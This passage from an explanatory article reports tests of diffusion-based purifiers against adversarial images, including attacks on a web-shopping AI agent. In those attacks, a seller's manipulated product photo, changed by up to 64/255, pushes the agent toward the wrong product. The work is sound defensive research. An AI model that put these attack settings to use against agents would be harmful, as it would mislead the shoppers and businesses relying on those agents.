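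One purifier can serve many classifiers if they all work on the kind of images the diffusion model was trained on. Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with diffusion models trained on different datasets and attacked it at 8/255. A model trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures, gave 90.4% clean accuracy and 37.9% under attack, about the same as a model trained on CIFAR-10 (90.8% and 35.5%). A model trained on photographs of food gave 82.8% and 7.7%.

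### Purifiers for web-browsing agents

Most of these tests use small, uncluttered images of a single object. An AI agent that shops online sees whole pages with several photos and a lot of small print, and any seller can upload a manipulated photo. Lin and colleagues built their agent on Qwen3-VL-8B, whose weights are public, so an attacker can use them to compute perturbations. They tested purifiers on their web-shop pages and on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs.

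The diffusion model works on images of 256×256 pixels, and shrinking a photograph to that size makes small text unreadable. On TextVQA, resizing the input lowered accuracy on clean images by 35.7 points, while purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution and taking a vote over 20 random runs lowered it by only 4.0. On web-shop pages, the losses were 16.5 points with resizing and 3.0 with tiling and voting.

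Lin and colleagues compared the purifiers with simple transformations that lowered clean accuracy by about as much. The undefended agent chose correctly on 93% of clean pages. The next table gives the share of correct choices on 60 attacked pages, each with one wrong product's photo changed by up to 64/255. This limit is four times the largest used in the 2017 competition. The change is visible, but people still recognise the products. Both attackers have the agent's weights.

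| Defence | Lost on clean pages | Oblivious attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, strength 16/255 | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier, noise level 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

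With JPEG compression, the agent made the right choice on 24 of the 60 pages under the oblivious attack and on 5 under the adaptive one. An attacker doesn't need to know the exact compression setting. In a separate test on TextVQA at 8/255, JPEG at quality 20 kept 70.6% accuracy against attacks prepared for qualities of 60 and above. Adding an attack prepared for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered this to 58.5%.

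Divide-and-Conquer is a diffusion purifier that adds extra noise wherever the model's attention is strongest. This targeting doesn't seem to help, since the purifier had nearly the same accuracy without it (84.2%) under the oblivious attack. Lin and colleagues also cut its denoising steps from 200 to four, which reduced the time per run from 46 seconds to about one with hardly any loss of accuracy.

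Diffusion purifiers kept far more accuracy than JPEG compression under both attackers, but their accuracy under the adaptive attack is probably overstated. That attack took 60 steps and averaged over two purifications at each step, whereas Du and colleagues used 100 steps and 20 purifications on CIFAR-10. When Lin and colleagues extended the attack to 180 steps and added a restart on 20 of the pages, accuracy fell from 95% to 80% for the purifier with a fixed noise level of 0.2, but by only 2.5 points for Divide-and-Conquer.
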